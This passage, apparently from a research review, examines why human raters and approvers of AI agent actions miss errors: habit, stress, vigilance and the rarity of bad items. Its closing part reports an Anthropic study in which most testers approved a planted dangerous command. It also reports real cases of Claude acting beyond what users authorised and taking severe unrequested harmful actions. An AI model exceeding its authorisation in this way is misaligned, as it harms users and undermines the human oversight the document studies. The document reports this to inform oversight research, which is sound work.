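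In the seventh session, the first group learned that Sam was bored with one of these pleasures and that they should stop responding to the two buildings that led to it. The second group learned that two of the organisations had changed their preferred method of contact, so the player now had to cycle instead of phoning, or phone instead of cycling. Each group then did 360 trials in which they had to respond on the last of three tones, with 200 to 1,400 milliseconds to prepare.

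The second group, which took the remapping test, behaved much as Hardwick's participants had. When they had 200 to 500 milliseconds to respond, they chose correctly on 89 per cent of trials with an unchanged building and 64 per cent of trials with a changed one. The rate of old responses fell by 19 percentage points when they had 500 to 800 milliseconds and by 28 points when they had the most time.

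Raw responses in the devaluation test did not follow this pattern. Even with the least time, people held back on about 83 per cent of the trials that led to the unwanted picture. With more time, they responded four to seven percentage points more often, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Much of this increase came from two people who appeared to be reversing the instructions. Without them, the increase was clear only between 800 and 1,100 milliseconds.

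Counting these responses alone is misleading, because hurried players were hesitant in general. At the shortest times they also failed to respond on about 22 per cent of trials for the picture that Sam still wanted. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated an index that takes both into account:

Habit index = 1 − [P(respond | outcome wanted) − P(respond | outcome unwanted)]

Someone who always responds for the wanted picture and never for the other scores 0, and someone who makes no distinction between them scores 1. The average score fell from 0.38 at the shortest preparation times to 0.32 at the longest. A matching index for the remapping test fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. So once the researchers had allowed for hesitancy, extra time reduced habit-like responding in both tests, but the effect was many times larger in remapping.

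Rafei and colleagues think the difference arose mainly because only the devaluation test let players play safe by not responding. Such early caution looks exactly like good control, whereas a player who has to press something may make the old response first.

Memory also mattered. By the last session, players' average score on a quiz about which building led to which picture had dropped from 93 to 79 per cent. The experimenters corrected mistakes before the test, but players who had remembered less still tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted pictures. A player who is unsure which buildings lead to faces cannot reliably avoid faces, however carefully she thinks. The experimenters also did not check whether players had stopped wanting the devalued picture.

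This study cannot show that the six days of practice caused the old responses, because it had no briefly trained group. Hardwick's comparison of long and brief practice partly makes up for this. With only two responses to choose from, some guesses would also have matched the old response by chance, but guessing is unlikely to explain all of the old responses, because scores were much better on unchanged buildings.

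### When the practised response is sometimes wrong

The response that was right for a rater's last ten items may be wrong for the next one. This happens more often than a rule reversing overnight, which is rare. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. Sixty people watched for targets in four positions and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In some blocks the targets repeated a sequence of twelve positions, which people in such tasks mostly learn without noticing. In other blocks the order was random. Each person did 6,720 trials over two days.

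On 15 per cent of trials, two targets appeared and the participant could choose between them. One earned a point 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and people had been told which positions paid better. In the repeating blocks, the next step of the sequence sometimes coincided with the better target and sometimes with the worse one. The researchers' simplest rule for these choices was

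p(better target) = σ(θ_Q · ΔQ + θ_Rep · ΔR)

where σ is the same function that turns differences in reward into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. ΔQ is the difference between the values a person has learned for the two targets. ΔR is the difference in repetition. To calculate it, the researchers took all the earlier occasions on which the person had made the same last two key presses, and counted how often each of the two keys had come next. The weights θ_Q and θ_Rep say how much value and repetition count for that person.

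Suppose ΔQ is 0.6, θ_Q is 4 and θ_Rep is 1. With no sequence to follow, ΔR is about 0 and the person picks the better target 92 per cent of the time. If a well-practised sequence leads to the better target, ΔR might be 0.9, and the figure rises to 96 per cent. If it leads to the worse target, ΔR is −0.9 and the figure drops to 82 per cent.

The rule also implies that repetition matters most when the options are close in value. If the two targets were equally valuable, ΔQ would be 0 and the same habit would raise the chance of choosing the habitual target from 50 per cent to 71 per cent. Nobody has fitted the rule to raters, but if a similar one holds for people comparing two answers, habit would distort their choices most on pairs of nearly equal quality.

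Participants chose the better target about 85 per cent of the time overall. They chose it more often when the sequence led to it and less often when it did not. Models that included repetition predicted their choices better than models based on value alone. The random blocks had the same deadline and payoffs as the blocks with the sequence, so the comparison is good evidence that repetition itself swayed people.

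The best-fitting model added a term to the simple rule. This term applied only when value and repetition favoured different targets, and it increased with the strength of the weaker preference. For 30 of the 60 participants, there was substantial evidence for this model over the simple rule, while for 7 the evidence favoured the simple rule. About half of the participants therefore seem to have suppressed the habit within 600 milliseconds when it conflicted with their goal. Across the whole group, the two models fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that repetition influences choices.

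Response times gave some idea of how people managed it. Wagner and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice. When the sequence led to the better target, people began the trial leaning towards it. When it led to the worse one, the evidence built up more slowly, as if they had to work against the habit. They were about 17 milliseconds slower in this case than when habit and goal agreed.

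Everyone in the experiment had the same deadline, so it cannot show what more time would have changed. It is evidence against the idea that people in a hurry cannot help following their habits. Participants could spot the conflict fairly easily because both targets were on the screen and the better positions never changed. Wagner and colleagues caution that this kind of adjustment may be much harder where the signs are weak or keep changing. A rater comparing two answers gets no signal when the longer one is worse.

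### Half a second and five minutes

The strictest deadlines in these experiments are unlike anything in ordinary work, so some researchers have looked for habits without using them. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, had people move an avatar through a small three-step maze for either 200 or 600 trials. Everyone then learned a second version of the maze in which two keys were swapped. In the test, the two versions alternated at random, and the avatar's colour showed which one applied, but only at the first step. At the last step, people had three seconds and could press as many times as they liked, which let them correct themselves.

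The researchers measured how much more often people mistakenly pressed the first version's keys during the second version than the other way round. Between about half a second and one and a half seconds, this bias was larger in the group with 600 practice trials. By two to three seconds, the difference between the groups had mostly disappeared.

Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, report the same pattern in 73 students, after excluding about half of those they tested, some for pressing keys at random. Extra practice reliably reduced slips in the version students knew well. It also seemed to increase slips in the new version, but not by enough to rule out chance. Of the two effects, the second would worry an employer who had just changed a guideline.

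A habit can also slow people down without changing their answer. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) had people feed cookies to aliens for prizes over three days, with some cookies appearing 3.5 times as often as others. When one prize lost its value and people had to switch to the other alien, they were slower and less accurate with the cookies they had practised more. According to Molinero and colleagues, an earlier study by Luque and colleagues found that practice made switching harder when people had 500 milliseconds or less to respond, but not when they had four seconds.

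| Experiment | Practice | Habit visible | Mostly gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwick and colleagues | 4 days, 4,000 trials | 300 to 600 ms | After about 900 ms |
| Luque and colleagues | 3 days | With 500 ms or less to answer | With 4 seconds to answer |
| Rafei and colleagues, remapping | 6 days, 1,440 trials | 200 to 500 ms | After about 800 ms |
| Oh and Collins | 600 trials, under an hour | 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds |

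These times are the main objection to applying the research to raters. A rater with five minutes for a comparison has about a hundred times as long as the slowest of these effects lasted. Even a skimmer who finishes in two minutes has ample time for the right response to overtake the old one. If only the race in Hardwick's model mattered, a rater who knew the new guideline would overcome her habit before she finished the first sentence.

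The word "hurried" in the second premise also covers two situations. A hurried person in the laboratory has too little time to recall a rule she already knows, while a hurried rater at work has too little time to read both answers and check the facts. Hurrying can make the rater's judgment worse, but the obvious explanation is that she skips steps on purpose, as the skimmer does. Experiments with half-second deadlines give no reason to think that a five-minute timer turns her final choice into a habit.

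One reply is that a rater comparing answers makes many small decisions before the final click. She decides which answer to read first, whether to read past the opening paragraph, whether to look up a claim and when she has seen enough. Many of these decisions take a second or less, and practice could make them automatic while she still thought carefully about the verdict. In the ibuprofen example, a rater might look for headings and a confident tone, honestly weigh what she has found, and never look for a warning about blood pressure tablets.

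Extra time would not necessarily correct a habit like skipping paragraphs. Hardwick's participants could see the symbol and knew the new rule, so the right response came to mind if they waited. A rater who has skipped a paragraph won't learn what was in it by waiting. She has to go back and read it, and she may have no reason to think she should.

Habit might also affect what a rater is trying to do. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris proposed that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. On this view, the familiar layout of two answers side by side could lead a rater to look for the more thorough-looking one. She might then reason slowly and carefully, but the most important part of her judgment, the choice of what to look for, would still be habitual.

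The evidence only partly supports this reply. The carrot experiment that Wood describes suggests that people can form a habit of choosing a kind of thing, wherever it is. Oh and Collins go further in their second report, suggesting that a habit can be the goal-directed use of an overpractised policy, meaning a whole set of learned responses. Their model reproduced students' errors by mixing the responses learned for the two versions of the maze. But those errors faded within about two seconds, once people had a chance to correct themselves, and the maze didn't involve reading or weighing evidence.

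To test the reply, experimenters could give new and veteran raters the same new guideline about length, then record what they read as well as what they chose. If only the veterans skipped parts of the shorter answers, despite understanding and accepting the guideline, that would support the reply. For now, the idea that raters have habitual ways of reading and habitual aims is a plausible conjecture based on much simpler tasks.

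### One click compared with a long read

Approval prompts resemble the laboratory tasks in speed as well as form, since a practised programmer could easily answer one within a second. At 50 approvals a day, she would also reach Oh and Collins's 600 trials in 12 working days and Hardwick's 4,000 in 80. However, repetitions spread over months may not have the same effect as those packed into a few sessions.

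In one respect, her position is worse than that of the people in the experiments. They could recognise a symbol or a coloured building almost at once, so they had the information they needed at about the same time as they felt the urge to respond. But a command that deletes a folder can take several seconds to read. If the box itself has become the cue, she may click before she has any evidence that this request is different. The speed of Hardwick's 20-day group suggests that this can happen without a timer.

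The rater may be better off in another respect, because refusing can be as simple as not clicking, and people seem to be good at holding back. Rafei's players held back on most trials with less than half a second to prepare. According to Rafei and colleagues, Du and Haith (2025) found that practice made holding back harder only for associations that people had brought from outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Clicking "OK" to dismiss a box might be such an association for anyone who has used computers for years, but this is a guess.

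If careless approvals come from habit, experienced users should mistakenly approve a dangerous kind of request more often than newcomers who answer just as fast, when both groups know it is dangerous and do not want it to go through. The difference should shrink when both groups take longer. Speed alone would not show that a careless approval was habitual.

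## Fatigue, mental load and rare errors

If a programmer approves a dangerous command at five in the afternoon, her employer can't tell why from the mistake alone. She might have acted from habit, or she might have been tired, stressed or still thinking about an email. She might also have approved it just as readily at nine in the morning, because dangerous commands are so rare that she hardly expects one.

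### Stress

The case that stress makes people act out of habit began with *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2009). One group of students held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera filmed them. A control group used warm water and had no audience. Everyone then spent half an hour choosing one symbol from each pair they were shown, and choosing certain symbols often earned them a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, and chose between the symbols again without getting either drink.

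In this outcome devaluation test, the unstressed students shifted away from the symbol for the drink that matched their meal, while the stressed students kept choosing it. But among the 60 students analysed, only 28 per cent of the stressed group could say which symbols led to which drinks, compared with 58 per cent of the unstressed group. Some of the apparent habit may therefore have been poor memory.

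In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with 80 people and its 2010 follow-up with 95, using materials from the original lead author. Stress made no difference in either. But the unstressed groups did not turn away from the devalued drink either, so they showed no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. In the first experiment, the meal had lowered people's liking for both drinks. The failed replications therefore cast as much doubt on the snack method as on the effect of stress.

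Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, did not use food. Their 129 participants first learned which key would turn the background of a picture blue or orange. Half were then put under stress, either by a mock job interview in front of a jury or by arithmetic with one foot in ice water. Over the next 784 trials, everyone earned money or avoided losing it by pressing one particular key for each picture. The payments then stopped, and participants went back to the colour task. They were slower and made more mistakes when the right key conflicted with the one they had practised, but stress did not increase this interference. The data favoured no effect of stress over some effect by about five to one. Chronic stress, which was measured by questionnaire and is closer to what overworked raters describe, did not predict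 the interference either.

Some studies do link stress to habitual responses. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that stressed people adjusted less to devaluation in a task they had learned almost perfectly. Otto, Raio and colleagues, in *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, found that the effect of stress depends on how much people can hold in mind. Stress may well promote habits in some people and some tasks, but the evidence is too inconsistent to assume that a stressful shift does so in raters.

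### A second task in mind

Planning takes mental effort, so a person whose mind is occupied may plan less. Researchers have tested this with the two-step task, which separates planning from repeating whatever was last rewarded. In one version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to a red planet 70 per cent of the time and to a blue planet otherwise, while ship B does the reverse. On each planet the player picks one of two aliens, which may give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

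The informative trials are the ones where a ship goes to the unusual planet. Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on blue and gets treasure. A model-free learner picks A again, because treasure followed. A model-based learner works out that B is the better way back to the blue planet and switches. Most people do a bit of both, and researchers estimate the mixture with a weight w:

Q(ship) = w · Q_planned + (1 − w) · Q_stored

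A pure planner has a w of 1, and someone who relies entirely on stored values has a w of 0.

Otto and colleagues added a memory task in *The Curse of Planning* (2013). On some trials, players saw two numbers that differed in value and printed size. They had to remember them until the end of the trial, when a prompt asked which side had held the larger value or the larger print. Kool, Cushman and Gershman write in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that people relied heavily on the model-free strategy on these trials and showed almost no planning. The shift came and went from trial to trial, unlike a habit that builds slowly.

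Practice can make planning easier to keep up under mental load. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), 22 newcomers to the two-step task planned less when they had to remember numbers, and their w fell by 0.12. Another 23 people practised the task alone for two days and had to remember numbers only on the third day, and their w did not fall. This result conflicts with the argument from habit, which assumes that repetition wears deliberation away.

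The numbers still made the trained players learn more slowly from recent rewards and choose more randomly. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports the same two effects in 56 people doing a different learning task. Such random mistakes would add noise to preference labels without favouring longer answers or answers with headings.

A low w is also not the same as a habit. Miller and colleagues, as described earlier, reject the idea that habits consist of model-free learning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that some model-free strategies can look like planning in tasks of this kind. Otto's experiment is good evidence that people plan less on an unfamiliar task when their minds are busy. A rater who must remember two long answers and a list of criteria may be in that position during her first week, and less so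 by her tenth, when the task is more familiar.

### When thinking is worth the effort

People may also plan less because they judge that planning isn't worth it. Kool and colleagues describe a model by Keramati and others in which thinking costs time, and the price of that time is whatever the person could have earned by acting at once. In simple form, a person deliberates when

G > R × t

where G is the expected gain from thinking, t is the time it takes and R is the reward per unit of time from acting without it. The skimmer in the earlier example earns $37.50 an hour by comparing lengths. Reading both answers would take him three more minutes, worth about $1.88 at that rate. Unless he expects careful reading to bring him more than $1.88, this rule tells him to skim.

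The model also explains why practice could reduce deliberation. As stored values become more reliable, planning adds less, so G shrinks while planning remains as demanding. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports a later experiment in which people seemed to plan a few steps ahead, use stored values for everything beyond, and plan fewer steps under time pressure. A rater could similarly check the first claim in an answer and rely on a general impression for the rest.

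Kool and colleagues tested whether people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. Among 197 players of the usual two-step task, those who planned more won no more. The researchers then designed a version in which planning increased winnings, and the correlation between planning and winnings was 0.55 among 184 players. When they multiplied the reward by five on randomly chosen trials, people planned more on those trials in the new version but not in the old one. Higher stakes led people to plan more only where planning had been increasing their winnings.

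According to Kool and colleagues, neither Keramati's model nor its close relatives predict the effect of stakes. These models also have the problem that working out whether to think takes thought. Kool and colleagues suggest instead that people learn from past rewards how rewarding each way of deciding tends to be. If that is right, a rater who gets the same pay for careful and careless labels would gradually learn not to take care. Her carelessness would look very much like a habit, since it would grow with repetition, but it should fade once accurate labels earn her more, although perhaps only after she has had time to notice.

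### Decision fatigue

*Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* describes a dataset of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined these rulings and found that prisoners' chances of a favourable ruling fell during each session and recovered after a food break. The usual explanation is that making decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

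*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* sets out two objections. The judges may have heard cases in an order related to their difficulty, so the later prisoners may have had weaker claims. A simulation also showed that the pattern could be partly an artefact if favourable rulings take longer. A judge with ten minutes left before lunch, for example, might start another case only if she expects to finish it, and the short cases would mostly end in refusal. Refusals would then be more common at the end of the session even if she were not tired.

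The same paper studied loan officers at a bank and attributes costly lending decisions to fatigue. This design is much stronger on the question of order, because software assigned the cases and the officers couldn't choose which came first. By contrast, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* reached the conclusion in its title. It also argues that researchers seldom say beforehand which way fatigue should push a decision, which makes it easy to explain whatever they observe. Rating has this problem too. If tired people choose the easy option, a judge refuses parole and a programmer clicks "allow", but it is not obvious what the easy option is for a rater choosing between two answers.

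The theory behind decision fatigue has weaker support. Roy Baumeister and others proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited resource, whose exhaustion they called ego depletion. In the standard test, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second demanding task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own review of published studies found that depleted people did 0.62 standard deviations worse on the second task. When another team corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect nearly vanished. Then 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with one shared procedure and found no depletion.

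Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the laboratories had left out part of the original task. In Baumeister's version, people first crossed out every letter "e" in a text until this became a habit, and only then got a new rule that required them to hold back. The laboratories used the complicated rule without first building the habit. Dang's objection is fair, and it matters here because raters must also override an old response when a guideline changes. But the objection alone does not show that the theory is right. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* found no depletion in a separate multi-laboratory dataset, and even Englert and Bertrams (2021), who defend the idea against a later multi-site test in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue only that the question is still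 open.

Raters do get tired, and someone who has stayed up all night waiting for tasks will probably work badly. But it is doubtful that making decisions uses up a special resource, which would make the three-hundredth comparison necessarily worse than the third.

### Losing track of rare targets

The vigilance decrement is far better supported. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched or listened for occasional brief signals, and their detection rate dropped after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of work that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that the drop is not a habit, since a phone call should not make a habit disappear.

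Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer. She may become less able to tell targets from other items (a loss of sensitivity), demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or stop looking for moments at a time. All three would lower her detection rate, but researchers can sometimes tell them apart by her false alarms. Suppose she starts by catching 84 per cent of targets and wrongly reporting 16 per cent of harmless items, and later catches only 60 per cent of targets. Her false alarms should drop to about 4 per cent if she has become stricter, or to about 11 per cent if she is ignoring some items altogether. If only her sensitivity has fallen, they should stay at 16 per cent or rise.

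Observers in these studies often raise very few false alarms from the start. A false-alarm rate near zero cannot fall much further, so increasing strictness looks just like lost sensitivity, as *Beyond detection rate* explains. This has made the field's history confusing. A review from the 1970s found that greater strictness explained most of the decrement. See and colleagues (1995) later analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority.

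Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion with an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When distinguishing these words from the real targets, people became stricter but no less sensitive. More recently, researchers reanalysed a large dataset with a method that can detect lapses of attention, and found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think losses of sensitivity shouldn't be dismissed altogether, and they don't expect a single explanation to cover every task.

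Vigilance can decline quickly. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people without feedback lost about one standard deviation of sensitivity over 18 minutes. They were doing 50 trials a minute, though, and most classic experiments use signals that observers miss if they look away, whereas an AI answer stays on the screen until the rater moves on. Someone watching agent actions scroll past is in a situation much closer to that of Mackworth's observers.

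Greater strictness may be a sensible adjustment. One explanation in Klein and Feltmate's review is that people begin a session expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare the targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this. On this account, the same adjustment lowers their detection rate.

### Why a fresh rater misses rare errors

Signal detection theory, which many of these researchers use, shows how much a sensible adjustment can cost. Suppose each item gives the rater an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless items average 0 on this scale and bad items average d′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The rater flags any item whose impression exceeds some threshold. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should flag an item only when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a harmless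 one:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of bad items. On the scale of suspicion, this rule puts the threshold at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

Suppose a rater has a d′ of 2 and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If half the items are bad, β is 1 and the threshold is 1. Bad items average 2, so about 84 per cent of them exceed the threshold and she catches them. If only 3 per cent of items are bad, β is 0.97/0.03, or about 32, and the threshold rises to 2.74. She then catches only about 23 per cent of the bad items, even though her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same.

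Among 1,000 items with 30 bad ones, she catches 7, misses 23 and wrongly flags 3 harmless ones. With her old threshold she would have caught 25 but raised about 154 false alarms. Missing most of the bad items is the best policy here because warnings are so often wrong.

The answer depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the ideal rater catches 66 per cent. For an approver whose agent could delete a company's records, a miss might be a thousand times as bad as a needless refusal. She should then catch more than 99 per cent, but she would also have to stop about three quarters of the harmless requests, and few people would put up with that for long. A rater probably also responds to the consequences she faces herself. If nobody ever traces a missed error back to her, while every false alarm slows her down, she has reason to set her threshold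 even higher.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that cutting the share of displays with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible. Targets are extremely rare in screening mammography, with three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

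When targets were rare, Wolfe's searchers missed fewer of them than the formula predicts for an ideal searcher. If they made both kinds of error equally often when half the displays had a target, their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.95. An ideal searcher with that sensitivity who treated both errors as equally bad would miss about 53 per cent of targets at the lower rate. Wolfe's searchers may have felt that a miss was worse than a false alarm, or they may not have realised how rare the targets were.

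A high threshold is only part of the explanation. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that people also give up the search sooner when targets are rare, and *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) notes that they answer "absent" faster. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, observers in some circumstances develop a bias towards the movement of pressing "absent", and make it before they have looked properly. This is close to a habit, and an approver who clicks "allow" 97 times in 100 is also practising one movement. Rare errors could therefore cause misses directly and also help a habit to form.

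Having the same rater check again may help distinguish random misses from habitual ones. *Errors in visual search* suggests that when targets are clearly visible, misses may be almost entirely random, so the same person would often catch the target on a second look. But a rater who habitually skips the last paragraph would probably miss the same error again.

This applies best to approval prompts and to raters who flag harmful or false outputs. A rater who must pick one of two answers can't respond "nothing wrong here", and one answer is usually better, so she has no such threshold for her final choice. Rarity can still affect how carefully she checks the answers before choosing. If cited facts are nearly always correct, she has less reason to look one up, and she misses the false claim about ibuprofen.

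### What a falling detection rate can mean

Each cause should affect a rating session differently. The effects in the table below are inferred from the experiments above, since most of those did not involve raters.

| Cause | Detection over a session | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Worsens with practice over days or weeks, mainly where the practised response is wrong | More time to answer or a changed screen; a break does little |
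| Stress | Drops after a stressful event, if at all | Recovery from the stress |
| Memory load | Varies from item to item with whatever else the rater must remember | Removing the second task, or practice |
| Thinking doesn't pay | Falls as the rater learns that care earns nothing | Rewarding accuracy |
| Decision fatigue | Falls with the number of decisions, if the effect is real | Rest |
| Vigilance decrement | Falls within the first half hour or so | A break, an interruption or feedback |
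| Rare errors | Low from the start, or falls as the rater learns how rare they are | More frequent errors or a higher cost for misses; a break does nothing |

Suppose a rater catches 80 per cent of planted errors at nine o'clock, 60 per cent at noon and 80 per cent again after lunch. The recovery suggests tiredness or lost vigilance, because a lunch break wouldn't break a habit or make errors less rare. If she still catches only 60 per cent after lunch, the cause may be habit, or she may have learned during the morning that errors are rare. To tell which, her employer could plant errors more often without changing anything else. If she had merely adjusted to their rarity, she should soon start catching a larger share of them, while a habit would take longer to change.

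## How carefully raters and approvers judge in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted a dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts in a test involving Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing else changed, so approving it did no damage.

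Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic also tried the commands on "auto mode", an automated check that can take over approvals from the user, and it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. If approving becomes a habit, refusals should fall like this, but the fall accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers were already approving about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on. Some may have formed the habit earlier in their own work, but Anthropic doesn't report how much they had used agents before.

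The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters chose the command's position at random. If they didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) had a similar problem when people checked AI-written sentences for its test of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. Reviewers rejected fewer sentences later in a session, but this was partly because the six people who reviewed the most rejected fewer sentences overall.

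Even if the positions were random, the fall could be due to tiredness, lapses of attention or a growing sense that dangerous commands are rare. As in the vigilance experiments, the false alarm rate could help separate these causes, but Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

The early figure seems more likely to reflect many testers not reading the prompt, or reading it and not minding, than the rarity of bad commands. Rarity could account for the figure. In the signal-detection example above, a rater with a d′ of 2 who expected one bad command in 50, and thought both kinds of mistake equally serious, would catch about 17 per cent. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so anyone who read them should have had a much higher d′.

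Wiping a folder does no harm if the folder belongs to a research vendor and exists only for the study, so a tester could reasonably not have minded. A tester who didn't mind had no reason to stop clicking "allow", whether or not clicking it had become a habit. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

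Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It made auto mode the default for many customers a week after publishing the study, and it says that agents get more work done with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more cautious. It reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and warns that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Some of those 52 actions were collected only because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own systems evidently do catch some dangerous actions, though we can't tell from the collection what share.

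Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

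The study is good evidence that paid testers in a safe environment approve most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence that repetition made them do so. We also can't tell from it whether they acted out of habit or indifference.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

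A programmer could have good reasons for this difference. Most commands are routine, so 97 per cent may be close to the right approval rate. Rejecting a plan often means asking for a different approach, which wastes little effort if the work hasn't begun. Plans also give her more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line. We can't conclude that people are careless with commands without knowing how many they should have refused.

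Some approval prompts tell even a careful reader too little to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. A programmer who approves it may have thought about it as carefully as the prompt allowed.

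In 80 of the reports, the user had turned approval off, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. About 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have weighed the annoyance against the risk and decided that the prompts aren't worth it, so their choice isn't habit. They may be wrong about the risk, but a bad accident or a better prompt could change their minds.

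Programmers' accounts also suggest that they adjust their care to the situation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Respondents said their decisions depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time available. These answers suggest goal-directed control, but people who approve actions automatically may not realize they do. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

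People can approve too much even without long practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request when they came up. A single simulated day leaves little time to form a habit. Participants may have skimmed the prompts or thought the extra actions were helpful.

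Most approvers also get little chance to learn from mistakes. Only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest would probably notice a bad approval only if it broke something they were using. Dickinson proposed that rats form habits when they rarely experience the consequences of what they do. If the same is true of people, these conditions favour habits, though the study doesn't test whether they form.

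### When nearly everything passes

A high approval rate also makes it hard to check whether people are reading. In the first round of the WarBias project, 16 students reviewed sets of three sentences in a spreadsheet and accepted 90.5 per cent of them. Two reviewers of the same set agreed 83 per cent of the time, which sounds reassuring. But suppose that each reviewer had accepted 90.5 per cent of the sets at random, without reading any:

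P(agree) = 0.905² + 0.095² ≈ 0.83

The reviewers agreed only as often as two people would have without looking at the sentences. Makovska and colleagues point out that some measures of agreement are misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and they prefer a measure that gives 0.80 out of 1. The problem remains, though, because the reviewers rarely rejected the same sentences.

The students weren't simply careless, though. When the same group answered multiple-choice questions with a clear right answer, two reviewers chose the same answer 93 per cent of the time, even though the right answers varied. Whether a sentence needs rewriting is a matter of taste, and careful readers can disagree about it.

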